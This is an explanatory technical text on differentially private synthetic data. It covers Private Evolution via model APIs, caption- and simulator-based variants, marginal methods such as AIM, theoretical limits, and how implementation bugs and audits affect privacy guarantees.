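Private fine-tuning requires access to a generator's weights, but many companies keep the weights secret and only let customers send requests and receive images. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (Lin, Gopi and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method for such models called Private Evolution, which doesn't train any model on the private images. A public model generates candidate images. Software counts how many private images are closest to each candidate and adds DP noise to the counts. The model then generates more images like the candidates with the highest noisy counts.

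### One round, step by step

The public model has to generate random images and make variations of a given image. A diffusion model can make a variation by adding some noise to the image and then removing the noise.

1. Ask the model for a set of random images. These are the first proposals.
2. Run the private images and the proposals through a public embedding network, a feature extractor that gives similar images similar lists of numbers.
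3. For each private image, find the proposal with the closest list and give that proposal one vote.
4. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every proposal's count, and set any count below a threshold to zero.
5. Draw proposals at random, with chances proportional to their noisy counts.
6. Ask the model for variations of the proposals drawn, and return to step 2 with these as the new proposals.

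The embedding matters because shifting an object by a few pixels changes the pixel values a lot but barely changes what the picture shows. Lin and colleagues mostly used Inception, a network that gives 2,048 numbers per image. They compared each private image with the average embedding of eight variations of a proposal, because the next round contains variations and not the proposal itself. If the images have labels, the method runs separately for each class.

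Suppose a hospital has 100 private scans and the model has proposed five images. The noise has a standard deviation of 5 votes and the threshold is 10.

| Proposal | Votes | Noise | Noisy count | After threshold | Chance in each draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | +3 | 49 | 49 | 53% |
| B | 31 | −6 | 25 | 25 | 27% |
| C | 15 | +4 | 19 | 19 | 20% |
| D | 6 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| E | 2 | +7 | 9 | 0 | 0% |

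About half of the next proposals will be variations of A. The round has an ε of about 0.7 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

### One image, one vote

Removing a scan from the hospital's collection lowers one count by 1 and leaves the others unchanged, so the sensitivity is 1. Replacing a scan can lower one count by 1 and raise another by 1, which changes the counts by a straight-line distance of √2. Neither figure depends on the number of pixels in a scan or the length of its embedding.

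Voting avoids much of the dimension problem. At ε just under 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, publishing the average of 100 colour photographs of 512 by 512 pixels would require adding noise of about 43 times the full pixel range to every pixel. Publishing one round of votes from the same photographs would require adding noise of about 7 votes to each count. The noise on the votes would be the same for photographs of 28 by 28 pixels.

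Drawing proposals and varying them is post-processing. The company that runs the public model therefore sees only requests that are already differentially private, and the hospital doesn't have to trust it with any scans. The hospital can also ask for further variations of the final images without increasing ε.

Each round of voting uses the private images again. T rounds with noise σ have the same privacy loss as one round with noise σ/√T. In one experiment by Lin and colleagues, with noise of about 2.8 votes, ε was 1.36 after the first round and 3.34 after five.

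When each image casts one vote, the privacy guarantee covers only individual images. To protect a whole patient, Ponomareva and colleagues suggest scaling down each person's votes so that the vector they form has a Euclidean length of 1. If a patient's twenty scans all favour different proposals, each scan then counts for about 0.22 of a vote.

### When noise swamps the votes

The number of private images fixes the number of votes, but every proposal adds another noisy count. With m proposals, the noise vector has a length of about σ√m. Noise added to pixels or weights grows the same way with their number, but here the data holder chooses m.

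Suppose the model had proposed 1,000 images to the hospital instead of five, and each of the 100 scans voted for a different one. With the same noise and threshold, about 24 images would pass the threshold on average, and about 20 of those would have no votes. The next round would consist mostly of variations of images that resemble none of the scans. If the model proposes too few images, however, there may be none close to the private ones.

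For CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues used 50,000 proposals for 50,000 private photographs, so each proposal received one vote on average. In their best-known run, the noise had a standard deviation of about 14 votes. Voting could still work because few of the first proposals looked like the private photographs, and those few received most of the votes. As the proposals improved, the votes spread out and became harder to distinguish from noise. A high threshold helped in early rounds but could later remove useful images. Gonzalez, Fanti and Ramdas (2025), in *Private Evolution Converges*, point out that a threshold can discard every vote.

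Lin and colleagues also tried the method on very small collections, using 100 photographs of each of two pet cats. They chose their own unpublished photographs to be sure that the public model, Stable Diffusion, had not trained on them. They started from the prompt "A photo of ragdoll cat", and 13 rounds of voting produced images with each cat's colouring, though in fewer poses than the originals. The guarantee of ε = 6.62 at δ = 10⁻³ applies to a single photograph, so it does little to protect a cat that appears in all 100.

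The prompt had already narrowed the search to the right breed. A good prompt may be harder to write for specialized fields such as healthcare. In *PCEvolve*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues report that noisy voting works poorly with small collections in such fields, and they propose a modified version.

### Everyday photographs and tissue

In 2023, Private Evolution reached an FID of 7.87 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.67, using a public diffusion model trained on ImageNet and no further training. The best private fine-tuning at the time had needed ε = 32 to get below 7.9. At ε = 3.34, a classifier trained on 50,000 of the synthetic images was 81.7 percent accurate on real photographs. As with De and colleagues' classifiers, these ε values don't count the privacy loss from trial runs.

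Because ImageNet includes CIFAR-10's classes, Private Evolution might have done well just by generating images from the right classes. Lin and colleagues tested this by comparing real ImageNet photographs from those classes with CIFAR-10, which gave an FID of 12.21. Private Evolution achieved a better FID at ε = 0.38, so the votes must have selected for more than the class.

Private Evolution did much worse on Camelyon17, the lymph-node tissue images, where guessing would be 50 percent accurate. A classifier trained on its synthetic images was 79.56 percent accurate at ε = 7.58, compared with 91.1 percent for private fine-tuning at ε = 10. The difference in ε explains little of the gap, because Private Evolution reached only 80.33 percent at ε = 10.

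Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to their method being limited to images the public model already produces, whereas fine-tuning changes the model. In a similar run, the votes favored the everyday objects that look most like stained tissue, with 54 percent of the final tissue images coming from requests for ImageNet's "honeycomb" class and another 28 percent from "velvet".

In principle, a diffusion model can produce any image, including a perfect tissue slide, and repeated selection makes unlikely images more likely. Lin and colleagues use this to explain why the method works on tissue. But an image that is possible in theory may never appear among the proposals. This problem was severe for handwritten digits in a later benchmark, where a classifier trained on images from Private Evolution with an ImageNet model was 27.9 percent accurate at ε = 1 and 32.7 percent at ε = 10. Most of the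 images contained no recognizable digit, so reducing the noise could not help much.

### Replacing the neural network with a simulator

The proposals can come from simulators instead of a neural network. A simulator is an ordinary program that produces data from a list of settings. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (Lin, Baltrusaitis and colleagues, 2025) used a program that draws text to produce handwritten digits. The program makes a random image by choosing settings at random, and a variation by slightly changing an image's settings.

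At ε = 1, this raised classifier accuracy on the digits from 27.9 to 89.1 percent. Without votes, the program's images gave 11.6 percent, about the same as guessing, so the improvement came from using the private digits to guide the program. Each request took less than 30 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with more than 2,400 seconds on a graphics processor for the neural network. But a program that draws text has a large advantage on this task, and the best private fine-tuning still did better, at 94.5 percent.

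For celebrity faces, the simulator's 1.2 million computer-generated images were public, but its code was not. If every image had been a proposal, the noise would have outweighed the votes, so the method started with a small random selection and used each image's nearest neighbours in the collection as its variations. At ε = 1, classifier accuracy improved from 70.5 to 80.0 percent, but FID worsened slightly, from 23.4 to 24.7. Selection cannot correct the framing of the computer-generated faces, which fill more of the image than the real ones do.

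A poor simulator can still help a neural network. Cartoon avatars alone gave an FID of 101.4 on the same faces. Using avatars in the first rounds and the ImageNet model in the later rounds reduced FID to 15.0, compared with 23.4 for the model alone. An ImageNet model rarely generates a face without guidance, and the avatars put the eyes, nose and outline in roughly the right places. But classifier accuracy rose only from 70.5 to 72.7 percent.

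With a simulator, the output can also be a different kind of data from the private records. In one test, the private records described how a simulated cart moved while balancing a pole, and the method produced controllers for the cart. After voting at ε = 1, 76 percent of the controllers succeeded or failed as labeled, up from about 50 percent at the start. Private fine-tuning would be hard to use here because it needs gradients, which the simulator doesn't provide.

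### Captions instead of pixels

Another way to search is through text. *Synthesize Privacy-Preserving High-Resolution Images via Private Textual Intermediaries* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPTI, in which a language model proposes captions and an image model draws a picture from each one. Every private image votes for the nearest picture, and the vote counts toward that picture's caption. The language model then rewrites the popular captions for the next round.

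The table gives FID at ε = 1 for Private Evolution and for two versions of the caption method. In the second version, the software also captions the private images, and the votes compare captions with captions.

| Private images | Private Evolution | Captions, votes compare pictures | Captions, votes compare captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 40.36 | 26.71 | 40.69 |
| European art | 76.50 | 50.78 | 62.54 |
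| Screenshots | 50.45 | 36.52 | 121.90 |
| Two cats | 64.62 | 119.74 | 116.55 |

Captions worked well for bedrooms and paintings, where a sentence or two can describe much of what matters. They failed for the cats, probably because many different cats fit the same description.

Captions can omit much of what a screenshot shows, and votes that compared only captions gave far worse results on screenshots than ordinary Private Evolution. Comparing images instead solved much of this problem, but the chosen captions then depended on the image model used to render them. When Wang and colleagues gave captions chosen with one image model to Imagen 3 and DALL-E 3, the FID scores were 72.13 and 150.68, respectively. A screenshot's caption leaves most of the layout to the image model, and each model fills it in differently. For bedroom images, the same switch made little difference, with scores of 26.58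 and 29.96.

On celebrity faces, captions also beat private fine-tuning of the same image model, with an FID of 37.96 against 57.01 at ε = 1. FID measures how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. Wang and colleagues did not train classifiers on the synthetic images to test their usefulness for a task. They also warn that the method may miss important features in specialized medical images, which current captioning and image models handle poorly.

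The two versions differ in whom the data holder must trust. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues captioned the private images with a commercial service, which requires sending the originals to the company that runs it. The version that compares pictures doesn't need captions, so a hospital could compute the embeddings on its own machines.

Captions can also help keep a group of images consistent. Kong and Syed (2025) generated photo albums at Google in *A picture's worth a thousand (private) words*. They used AI models to caption every photo and summarize every album, then privately fine-tuned two language models on the text instead of using votes. One model writes an album summary, the other writes photo captions to match it, and an image model generates the photos from the captions. Every caption in an album is based on the same summary, so the photos share a theme, such as a trip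 to pick apples.

Kong and Syed expect text to help privacy as well, because a description omits so much that an exact copy of a photo is unlikely even without DP. Text also takes much less computation to generate than images, so a developer can discard unwanted albums before generating their images. They compared the synthetic text with the real text and found very similar common topics, but they judged the photos only by eye.

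### What the theory explains

The original paper included a proof that Private Evolution approaches the private data, but it assumed that the dataset contains many copies of every private image. Gonzalez and colleagues removed that assumption in June 2025. They measured error by Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance that the real records would have to move to become the synthetic ones. For n records with embeddings of d numbers, they proved that a slightly modified version has an error of at most about

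d × (nε)^(−1/d)

leaving out logarithmic factors. The error does shrink as n grows, but extremely slowly. With d = 128, halving it would take about 2¹²⁸ times as many records, and Inception embeddings have 2,048 numbers. A bound this weak can't explain why a few rounds were enough for CIFAR-10.

McMillan, Talwar and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering*, offer a better explanation. A good generator's variations of a photograph are still realistic photographs, so they vary along far fewer than 2,048 dimensions. If the variations occupy a space of k dimensions, the error shrinks at a rate of about (nε)^(−1/k), regardless of d. The proof requires the variations to have a reasonable chance of moving towards each private record. An ImageNet model used to generate handwritten digits may not meet that condition.

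The new bound is still loose for images. The variations occupy an estimated 15 dimensions for text and 150 for images, both approximate. These estimates don't measure exactly the k in the theorem. But if k were 15, halving the error would take about 33,000 times as many records, and if k were 150, the bound would be as uninformative as the old one.

McMillan and colleagues also found a failure that more records would not fix. The usual ways of choosing the next proposals can miss a substantial fraction of the groups in the private data, even when those groups are few and clearly separate. Their version, GAPE, takes the distances between proposals into account, and they prove that it covers every large enough group that the generator can reach. The required size grows with √n, so the guarantee does not extend to a rare disease with a handful of scans. On real text, GAPE was competitive with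 earlier versions and covered more of the private data in several settings.

Other recent papers change the voting or apply the method to new tasks and data. *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* (2026) studies an alternative to giving each record's whole vote to one proposal. With whole votes, replacing a record either changes nothing or moves a full vote, even if the old and new records are nearly identical. *PE-means* (2026) adapts the method to clustering private data, and *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (2026) extends it to tables, where Gonzalez and colleagues had described its earlier success as limited.

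## High-dimensional tables and the proven limits of synthetic data

Noise overwhelms a table with many columns for the same reason it overwhelms an image with many pixels. Suppose 10,000 patients have each answered 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether they smoke or have diabetes. A hospital could add noise to every cell by randomized response, dividing ε = 1 equally among the 40 answers. Each published answer would be true only 50.6 percent of the time. The standard error would be about 4,000 for an estimate of the number of smokers, and about 160,000 for the number of smokers with diabetes, which is sixteen times the number of patients.

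Pooling the records doesn't help if the hospital then publishes a noisy count for each of the 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible combinations of answers, almost all of which are empty. At ε = 1, the Laplace noise on each count has a standard deviation of only 1.4, but adding up the counts for smokers gives an error of about a million. Setting the negative counts to zero would inflate the total number of patients by about 550 billion.

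The hospital can do much better by publishing marginals, which are tables of counts for a few columns at a time. The 40 questions form 780 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of answers. Each patient adds 1 to one count in each pair's table, so the sensitivity is √780, or about 28. With ε just under 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Gaussian noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 135 patients. If the hospital measures only 39 pairs, enough to link all 40 questions, the standard deviation falls to about 30.

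### Select, measure and estimate

Most practical methods for tables select some marginals, measure them with noise, estimate a distribution that fits the results, and draw synthetic records from it. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a leading method, AIM, which repeats the first three steps until it has used up its privacy budget.

Suppose a smaller table records whether each of 1,000 patients smokes, has lung disease, and is 60 or over. AIM has already measured each of these three columns separately and starts with a model in which they are unrelated. If 300 patients smoke and 200 have lung disease, the model predicts 60 smokers with lung disease, but the real number is 120.

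To select a marginal, AIM adds up the differences between the model's counts and the real ones, then subtracts the error that it expects the noise to add:

√(2/π) × σ × (number of counts)

With σ = 10 and four counts, the expected error is about 32. For smoking and lung disease, the differences add up to 240, which gives a score of 208. Age and lung disease score 168. For age and smoking, the differences add up to 20 and the score is −12, so measuring that pair would probably make the model worse. AIM can also give more weight to marginals that matter for a planned analysis. Because the scores depend on the private records, AIM uses the exponential mechanism to choose which marginal to measure.

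If AIM selects the two pairs with the highest scores, measuring them with σ = 10 gives an ε of about 0.69 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This figure excludes the privacy loss from the selection and the earlier counts.

| Patients | Real count | Noisy count | Fitted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers with lung disease | 120 | 112 | 115 |
| Non-smokers with lung disease | 80 | 84 | 87 |
| Smokers without lung disease | 180 | 191 | 189 |
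| Non-smokers without lung disease | 620 | 611 | 609 |
| 60 or over with lung disease | 130 | 139 | 136 |
| Under 60 with lung disease | 70 | 69 | 66 |
| 60 or over without lung disease | 270 | 258 | 260 |
| Under 60 without lung disease | 530 | 536 | 538 |

The noisy counts contradict each other. The smoking table implies that 196 patients have lung disease, and the age table implies 208. The estimation step finds the set of counts with the smallest sum of squared differences from the noisy counts that a single group of patients could have. After fitting, both tables give 202.

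The program can now draw synthetic patients, each with a 20.2 percent chance of having lung disease. A synthetic patient with lung disease has a 57 percent chance of being a smoker and a 67 percent chance of being 60 or over. Fitting the model and drawing from it are both post-processing.

AIM never measured age and smoking together, so the model treats them as unrelated among patients with the same disease status. It therefore predicts 139 smokers aged 60 or over, when there are 125. Ponomareva and colleagues consider selection arguably the most critical step because no estimation method can guarantee to preserve an unmeasured pattern.

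This table has only eight possible combinations, so the hospital could have published a noisy count for each. But with 40 questions, measuring 39 pairs takes 156 counts instead of 1.1 trillion. The estimation software, Private-PGM, also avoids listing every combination by storing only the relationships among the measured columns. If the marginals link too many columns to one another, even this takes too much memory, so AIM rejects any marginal that would push memory use past a set limit.

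Columns with many possible values are harder to handle. NIST's *Differentially Private Synthetic Data* explains that a marginal with more combinations has a weaker signal in each count. A table of 100 ages by 500 diagnoses has 50,000 cells, so 10,000 patients would average 0.2 per cell. Grouping values into ranges raises the counts but loses detail. In one standard dataset, capital gains run from 0 to 100,000, but 91 percent of people have none. If a program divides the column into 100 equal ranges and replaces each value with the midpoint of its range, the people with no gains appear to have gained 500. Ranges fitted to the data avoid this, but choosing them also uses privacy budget.

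The top four entries in NIST's 2018 competition for DP synthetic data used marginals, and the fifth used a GAN. The winner privately detected which columns were related and measured them three at a time.

### Why no fast method works for every table

*PCPs and the Hardness of Generating Synthetic Data* (Ullman and Vadhan, 2020) proves that, if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time DP algorithm can generate synthetic data that preserves even the two-column marginals of every table. For some fixed error γ above zero, every such algorithm fails on some table to keep all of these marginals within γ of their real values. One-way functions are functions that a computer can calculate quickly but cannot feasibly reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. An algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size. Adding records doesn't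 help as long as their number also stays within a fixed power of the number of columns.

A program can easily publish the marginals by adding noise to each count, but finding artificial records that match them all takes too long.

The proof uses a table in which every row contains a message and a valid digital signature. Anyone can check a signature with a public key, but producing a valid one requires a secret key. A synthetic table that preserves the share of rows with valid signatures must therefore contain some such rows. If one of them is a copy of a real row, it exposes a private record. If it is new, the algorithm has forged a signature, which it can't do in polynomial time.

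Dwork and other researchers had made this argument in 2009, but checking a signature involves many columns at once. Ullman and Vadhan extended it to pairs of columns by using probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs), which encode the evidence that a signature is valid so that a program can test it by reading just a few bits. Each row of their table holds evidence in this form, so each test involves only a few columns. If the synthetic table preserves the marginals, its rows pass these tests nearly as often, on average, as the real rows do. At least one synthetic row must then pass enough tests for a program to decode it into a valid signed message, which is again either a copy or a forgery.

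A fast algorithm that preserved these marginals would let an attacker recover a whole row of the original table, so the theorem also applies to definitions of privacy weaker than DP.

A recent result in computer science might seem to undermine this theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with n variables can be true. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the new algorithm's running time is roughly

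2^(n log log n / √(log n))

ignoring constants in the exponent. This is still far more than polynomial time, so it doesn't rule out one-way functions. They could not exist if P equalled NP, but that question remained open in November, as Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) notes. Ullman and Vadhan also remark that, under stronger cryptographic assumptions, private synthetic data would take almost exponential time. The new algorithm is itself almost exponential in their sense, so it doesn't contradict that remark either.

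### What escapes the theorem

An algorithm can satisfy all the other requirements if it can take exponential time. One early method adjusts a noisy count for every combination of answers, so its running time doubles with each yes-or-no column. This is feasible for ten columns, which have 1,024 combinations, but not for 40. Another method, private multiplicative weights, starts by giving every combination equal weight. It then repeatedly searches for a question on which the weighted table is inaccurate, adding noise to the search to protect privacy, and adjusts the weights. Its error grows only slowly with the number of questions, so Ponomareva and colleagues recommend it in theory when there are few records compared with questions and combinations. But it also has to store a weight for every combination.

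A fast algorithm can also preserve most marginals instead of all of them. Boedihardjo and colleagues describe an earlier polynomial-time method that does this for marginals of any number of columns, though with rather low accuracy. An analyst who needs a particular marginal cannot be sure it is among the accurate ones.

The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that work on typical data. Its proof uses tables of encoded digital signatures, which hospital records don't normally contain. AIM can do well on ordinary tables without contradicting the theorem because it isn't guaranteed to preserve every marginal of every table.

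A less familiar option is to change how analysts use the synthetic table. Ullman and Vadhan show that a fast algorithm can preserve marginals of any fixed number of columns if the analyst applies a separate correction to each average. However, standard software is designed for ordinary tables and would not apply these corrections.

### Accuracy as a distance

Marginals cover only questions chosen in advance, while Wasserstein distance, the measure used to analyse Private Evolution, covers many more. Suppose every column runs from 0 to 1 and the distance between two records is their largest difference in any column. If the Wasserstein distance between the real and synthetic tables is 0.02, then the two tables' averages will differ by at most 0.02 for any statistic whose values for two records differ by no more than the distance between those records. Many machine-learning methods also depend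 smoothly on the data, so they should give similar results on both tables.

This broader guarantee is hard to achieve in many dimensions. One way to build a synthetic table is to divide each of the d columns into k ranges, count the records in each of the kᵈ resulting cells and add noise. For the counts to stand out from the noise, each cell needs about 1/ε records on average, so kᵈ can be no more than about εn. Each cell then has a width of about

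(εn)^(−1/d)

and the synthetic records can be about that far from the real ones. With a million records and ε = 1, this is 0.001 for two columns, 0.1 for six, 0.5 for twenty and 0.87 for a hundred. No two records can be more than 1 apart, so the last figure guarantees almost nothing. Better methods can't improve this rate in general, according to Ponomareva and colleagues.

The rate can improve if the records vary in only a few independent ways. In *Differentially private low-dimensional synthetic data from high-dimensional datasets* (He, Strohmer and colleagues, 2025), the number of columns d in the exponent becomes d′, the number of directions in which the data really varies. For example, twenty laboratory measurements might all depend on three underlying factors. If anyone found those directions from the private records without noise, the directions themselves could reveal personal information,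 so the method finds them privately:

1. Compute the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of columns varies together, and add Laplace noise to it.
2. Find the d′ directions in which the noisy matrix shows the most variation. This is a private form of principal component analysis. Subtract a noisy average from the records and project them onto these directions.
3. Generate synthetic points in the smaller space from noisy counts.
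4. Convert the points back to the original columns, add the noisy average and move any value outside the range 0 to 1 to the nearest end.

Leaving out constant factors, He and colleagues prove that the expected error is at most

√(variance left out) + √(d′ × d^2.5 / (εn)) + √(d/d′) × (εn)^(−1/d′)

The first term measures what the chosen number of directions can't capture, the second comes from the noise in finding them, and the third comes from generating the synthetic points. For a million records with twenty columns, ε = 1 and three directions that capture everything, the terms add up to about 0.1, compared with 0.5 without this structure. The program can choose d′ from the noisy covariance matrix without using more privacy budget.

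An earlier method had nearly the same accuracy but took exponential time. The new method runs in polynomial time on any table. This is consistent with Ullman and Vadhan's theorem because the new method's error bound can be too large to be useful. The first term of the bound is large when the data varies in many directions.

Even perfect low-dimensional structure may not be enough for images. For the 60,000 MNIST digits, with 784 pixels each, the second term would be about 29 at ε = 1 and d′ = 3. Reducing it to 0.1 would require about five billion images. He et al. say it is an open question whether this term can be made smaller. The method is also limited to flat subspaces, whereas shifting or rotating a digit moves the image along a curved path in pixel space.

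### Sampling instead of adding noise

Private sampling, a method by Boedihardjo and colleagues, gets its randomness from sampling instead of added noise. It draws a set of candidate records uniformly at random from all possible yes-or-no records, without looking at the private data. It then weights the candidates so that their marginals match the private table's, and draws k synthetic records according to those weights.

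The random draws protect privacy if no single person can change the weights much. Suppose changing one private record multiplies or divides the probability of drawing any candidate by at most e^(ε/k). The probability of drawing a particular sequence of k records is the product of k such probabilities, so it changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which makes the synthetic table ε-differentially private. To release 1,000 records at ε = 1, the hospital must keep one patient from changing any candidate's probability by more than about 0.1 percent.

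Exact matching can break this limit. For some private tables, no set of weights reproduces the marginals, and changing one record can determine whether such weights exist. An algorithm that failed only when they didn't exist would reveal the difference between the two tables. Boedihardjo and colleagues solve this by moving the target marginals toward those of equally weighted candidates until valid weights exist, then choosing the weights closest to equal. This protects privacy, but the synthetic marginals may no longer match the private table's exactly.

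Their simplest theorem on matching marginals assumes that no combination of answers is vastly more likely than another. To cover all pairs among 40 questions, it also requires the number of private records and the number of candidates to each be much larger than about 45,000. Real health records are less evenly spread, since some combinations of answers are impossible. Images fit the assumption much worse. A random black-and-white image of 784 pixels looks like static, and reweighting any practical number of such images won't produce a handwritten digit.

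Synthetic data can therefore overcome the problems of high dimension only where the data has structure that the method can use. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a test comparing AIM with DP-TBART, a small neural network trained with DP-SGD to generate table rows one value at a time. AIM did better on ordinary tables, where marginals of a few columns captured most of the important patterns. DP-TBART did much better on Wikipedia text and on an artificial dataset designed to have patterns involving many columns at once.

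## What weakens the inherited guarantee in practice

The post-processing theorem always holds, but it preserves only the guarantee that the generator actually has. If a hospital chooses the wrong unit of privacy, or its software reads the real records at a step omitted from the privacy accounting, every model trained on the synthetic images inherits the weaker protection, whatever ε the hospital reports.

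### Ten scans from one patient

Suppose a hospital builds a generator with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for each scan, and one patient has ten scans in the collection. Let P₀ be the probability of some outcome with all ten scans present, P₁ the probability with nine, and so on. The guarantee for a single scan gives P₀ ≤ e^ε × P₁ + δ and P₁ ≤ e^ε × P₂ + δ. Substituting each inequality into the one before it gives, for k scans,

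P₀ ≤ e^(kε) × P_k + δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

Under this rule, called group privacy, the patient with ten scans gets an ε of 10 and a δ of about 0.13. That δ is thousands of times larger than the hospital intended.

The rule has to hold for every DP procedure, so it overstates the privacy loss for most of them. If the hospital only added Gaussian noise to a set of averages, ten scans could move the result ten times as far as one, and δ at ε = 10 would be about 0.004, which is still 400 times the original δ.

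To give every patient ε = 1, the hospital could run the procedure at ε = 0.1 per scan, or keep fewer scans from each patient. Ponomareva and colleagues describe keeping at most b records per person, with the median as a starting point for b. Keeping only one often wastes useful data. They also describe versions of DP-SGD that protect all of a person's records together with less noise than the group rule requires, but the standard software libraries protect only single examples.

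The hospital also has to know which scans belong to whom. A patient with two record numbers is protected only at twice the stated ε. Emails are harder to assign because each has a sender and one or more recipients. If the software counts an email only as the sender's, it doesn't fully protect a recipient's secrets.

### Uncounted looks at the real records

Generators for tables often need the smallest and largest value in each column. If the software reads these from the real records, and the oldest patient is 109 and the next oldest is 97, the synthetic table can contain a 109-year-old, which would be impossible if her record were removed. No finite ε can account for such an outcome, so δ would have to be at least as large as its probability. A fixed range such as 0 to 120 avoids the problem.

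A developer may also use the real data to choose a generator's settings. They might train 20 generators at ε = 1 each, compare their images with the real ones and release only the best. If each run behaved like plain Gaussian noise, releasing all 20 would have a total ε of about 5.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. That total excludes the comparison, which uses the real images again without adding noise. The developer could choose the settings on public images instead, or add noise to the comparison and include its privacy loss in the total.

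Filtering can leak information even when it is meant to protect privacy. Suppose the hospital deletes every synthetic scan that looks too much like a real one. If the generator would normally produce about 20 images close to Mr. X's scan, the chance of it producing none is roughly two in a billion. An attacker who has his scan and knows how the generator behaves can therefore treat the absence of similar images as strong evidence that he was a patient. If the hospital instead keeps only the synthetic scans that closely resemble real ones, the presence of a similar image can be evidence that he was a patient, because that image may survive only if his scan is in the collection.

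Repeated releases weaken the guarantee gradually. If a hospital trains a new generator on the same patients' data each month and publishes a synthetic dataset from it, with Gaussian noise and ε = 1 each time, the total ε is about 4 after a year and more than 10 after five years. Drawing more images from the first generator would not have increased ε.

Privacy accounting for DP-SGD usually relies on the assumption that each batch is an independent random sample, but most software shuffles the images and works through them in order. Ponomareva and colleagues report that the true ε can then be up to four times the calculated one. They also warn against batch normalization, a common network component that adjusts each image's values using the other images in the batch. Each image then affects the other images' gradients, so clipping its own gradient no longer limits its influence.

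### PATE-GAN and its faulty programs

Such mistakes easily get into published software, as happened with PATE-GAN, a popular DP generator for tables. *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) examined six public implementations, including three by some of PATE-GAN's inventors, and found 19 privacy violations.

PATE-GAN divides the private records into separate groups and trains a discriminator, called a teacher, on each group without noise. The generator produces artificial rows, the teachers vote on whether each row looks real, and the program adds Laplace noise to the votes. A student discriminator learns from the artificial rows and the noisy votes, and the generator learns from the student. Each real record belongs to only one group, so it can change only one teacher's votes.

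Four of the six programs broke this rule. Two used a single discriminator, trained on every record, instead of teachers. In a third, every teacher eventually trained on all the data. In the fourth, an indexing error gave all the teachers the same group, so one record in that group could change every vote.

Some errors were a single wrong symbol. One program used Python's ^, which performs a logical operation, instead of **, which raises a number to a power. Another multiplied where it should have divided. Four programs read the column ranges directly from the real data.

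One program also took as input the exact number of real records in each class, without adding noise to those counts or including them in ε. The counts seem to explain much of PATE-GAN's published accuracy. Ganev and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (guessing gives 0.5). On a credit dataset in which 0.17 percent of records were positive, classifiers trained on the program's synthetic data scored 0.500 without the class counts and 0.876 with them. The original PATE-GAN paper had reported 0.874.

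### How an audit detects a leak

Reading the code can reveal such errors, but an audit measures their effect. The auditor runs the generator many times on two neighbouring datasets, one with a target record and one without it, and an attack tries to tell from each output which dataset the generator used. If the procedure satisfies DP, the share of correct detections can be no more than e^ε times the share of false alarms, plus δ. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), which covers audits of DP software, explains that inverting this limit gives a lower bound on ε:

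ε ≥ ln((detections − δ) / false alarms)

For example, if an attack detects the target in 60 percent of the runs that include it and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the others, ε must be at least ln(0.60/0.05), or about 2.5. A program that promises ε = 1 must then contain an error. Auditors use cautious statistical bounds on these rates instead of the measured values, so that lucky guesses don't look like a violation.

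Ganev and colleagues tested six implementations of PATE-GAN with attacks that saw only synthetic rows. In one test, the data were four identical rows of zeros and a target row of ones, which is about as easy to detect as a record can be. In the other, the target was an unusual record from a real medical dataset. With ε set to 1, all six implementations leaked more than their guarantee allowed in both tests. Given the number of runs, even a perfect attack could not have proved an ε above about 4.7.

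Two of the PATE-GAN programs leaked even though they had divided the records correctly and their accountants overestimated the privacy loss, which should have made them too cautious. Ganev and colleagues suggest that they leaked because PATE-GAN and its privacy analysis differ from PATE, the older method it builds on. If so, fixing the code would not be enough. The researchers reported the errors to the developers in June 2024, but nobody had fixed any of them by February 2025.

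### What recent audits have measured

A correctly written generator can leak nearly as much as its guarantee allows. In *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*, Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych (2026) tested two leading methods for generating synthetic tables at ε = 1 and δ = 0.01. They measured leakage as μ, the number of standard deviations by which a record's presence shifts a Gaussian curve. The software allowed a μ of up to 0.45, and their attack showed that the actual μ was at least about 0.43. Earlier audits at ε = 1 had found no leakage, partly because they chose the attack's decision threshold badly.

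This was a worst case. The attacker saw the noisy counts as well as the synthetic table, the target was the only row of ones among rows of zeros, and the generators measured only single columns. But it shows that the real leakage can be close to the formal limit, so a data holder can't assume it is much smaller.

Records seem to leak less when they are more ordinary. In *Canaries in the Bank*, Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026) audited Private Evolution on reviews and tweets, with each user's texts protected as one unit. The theoretical ε for one round of voting was 1.695. The auditor could see the noisy vote counts and plant 64 texts among 8,192 candidates to attract the target's votes.

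| Attack | Lower bound on ε, reviews | Lower bound on ε, tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Real user, no planted texts | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Real user, best planted paraphrases | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Artificial user with random strings | 1.11 | 1.09 |

The artificial user was easier to detect because real people's votes rarely went to random strings. A person whose records are unlike everyone else's may likewise be more exposed than the figures for ordinary users suggest.

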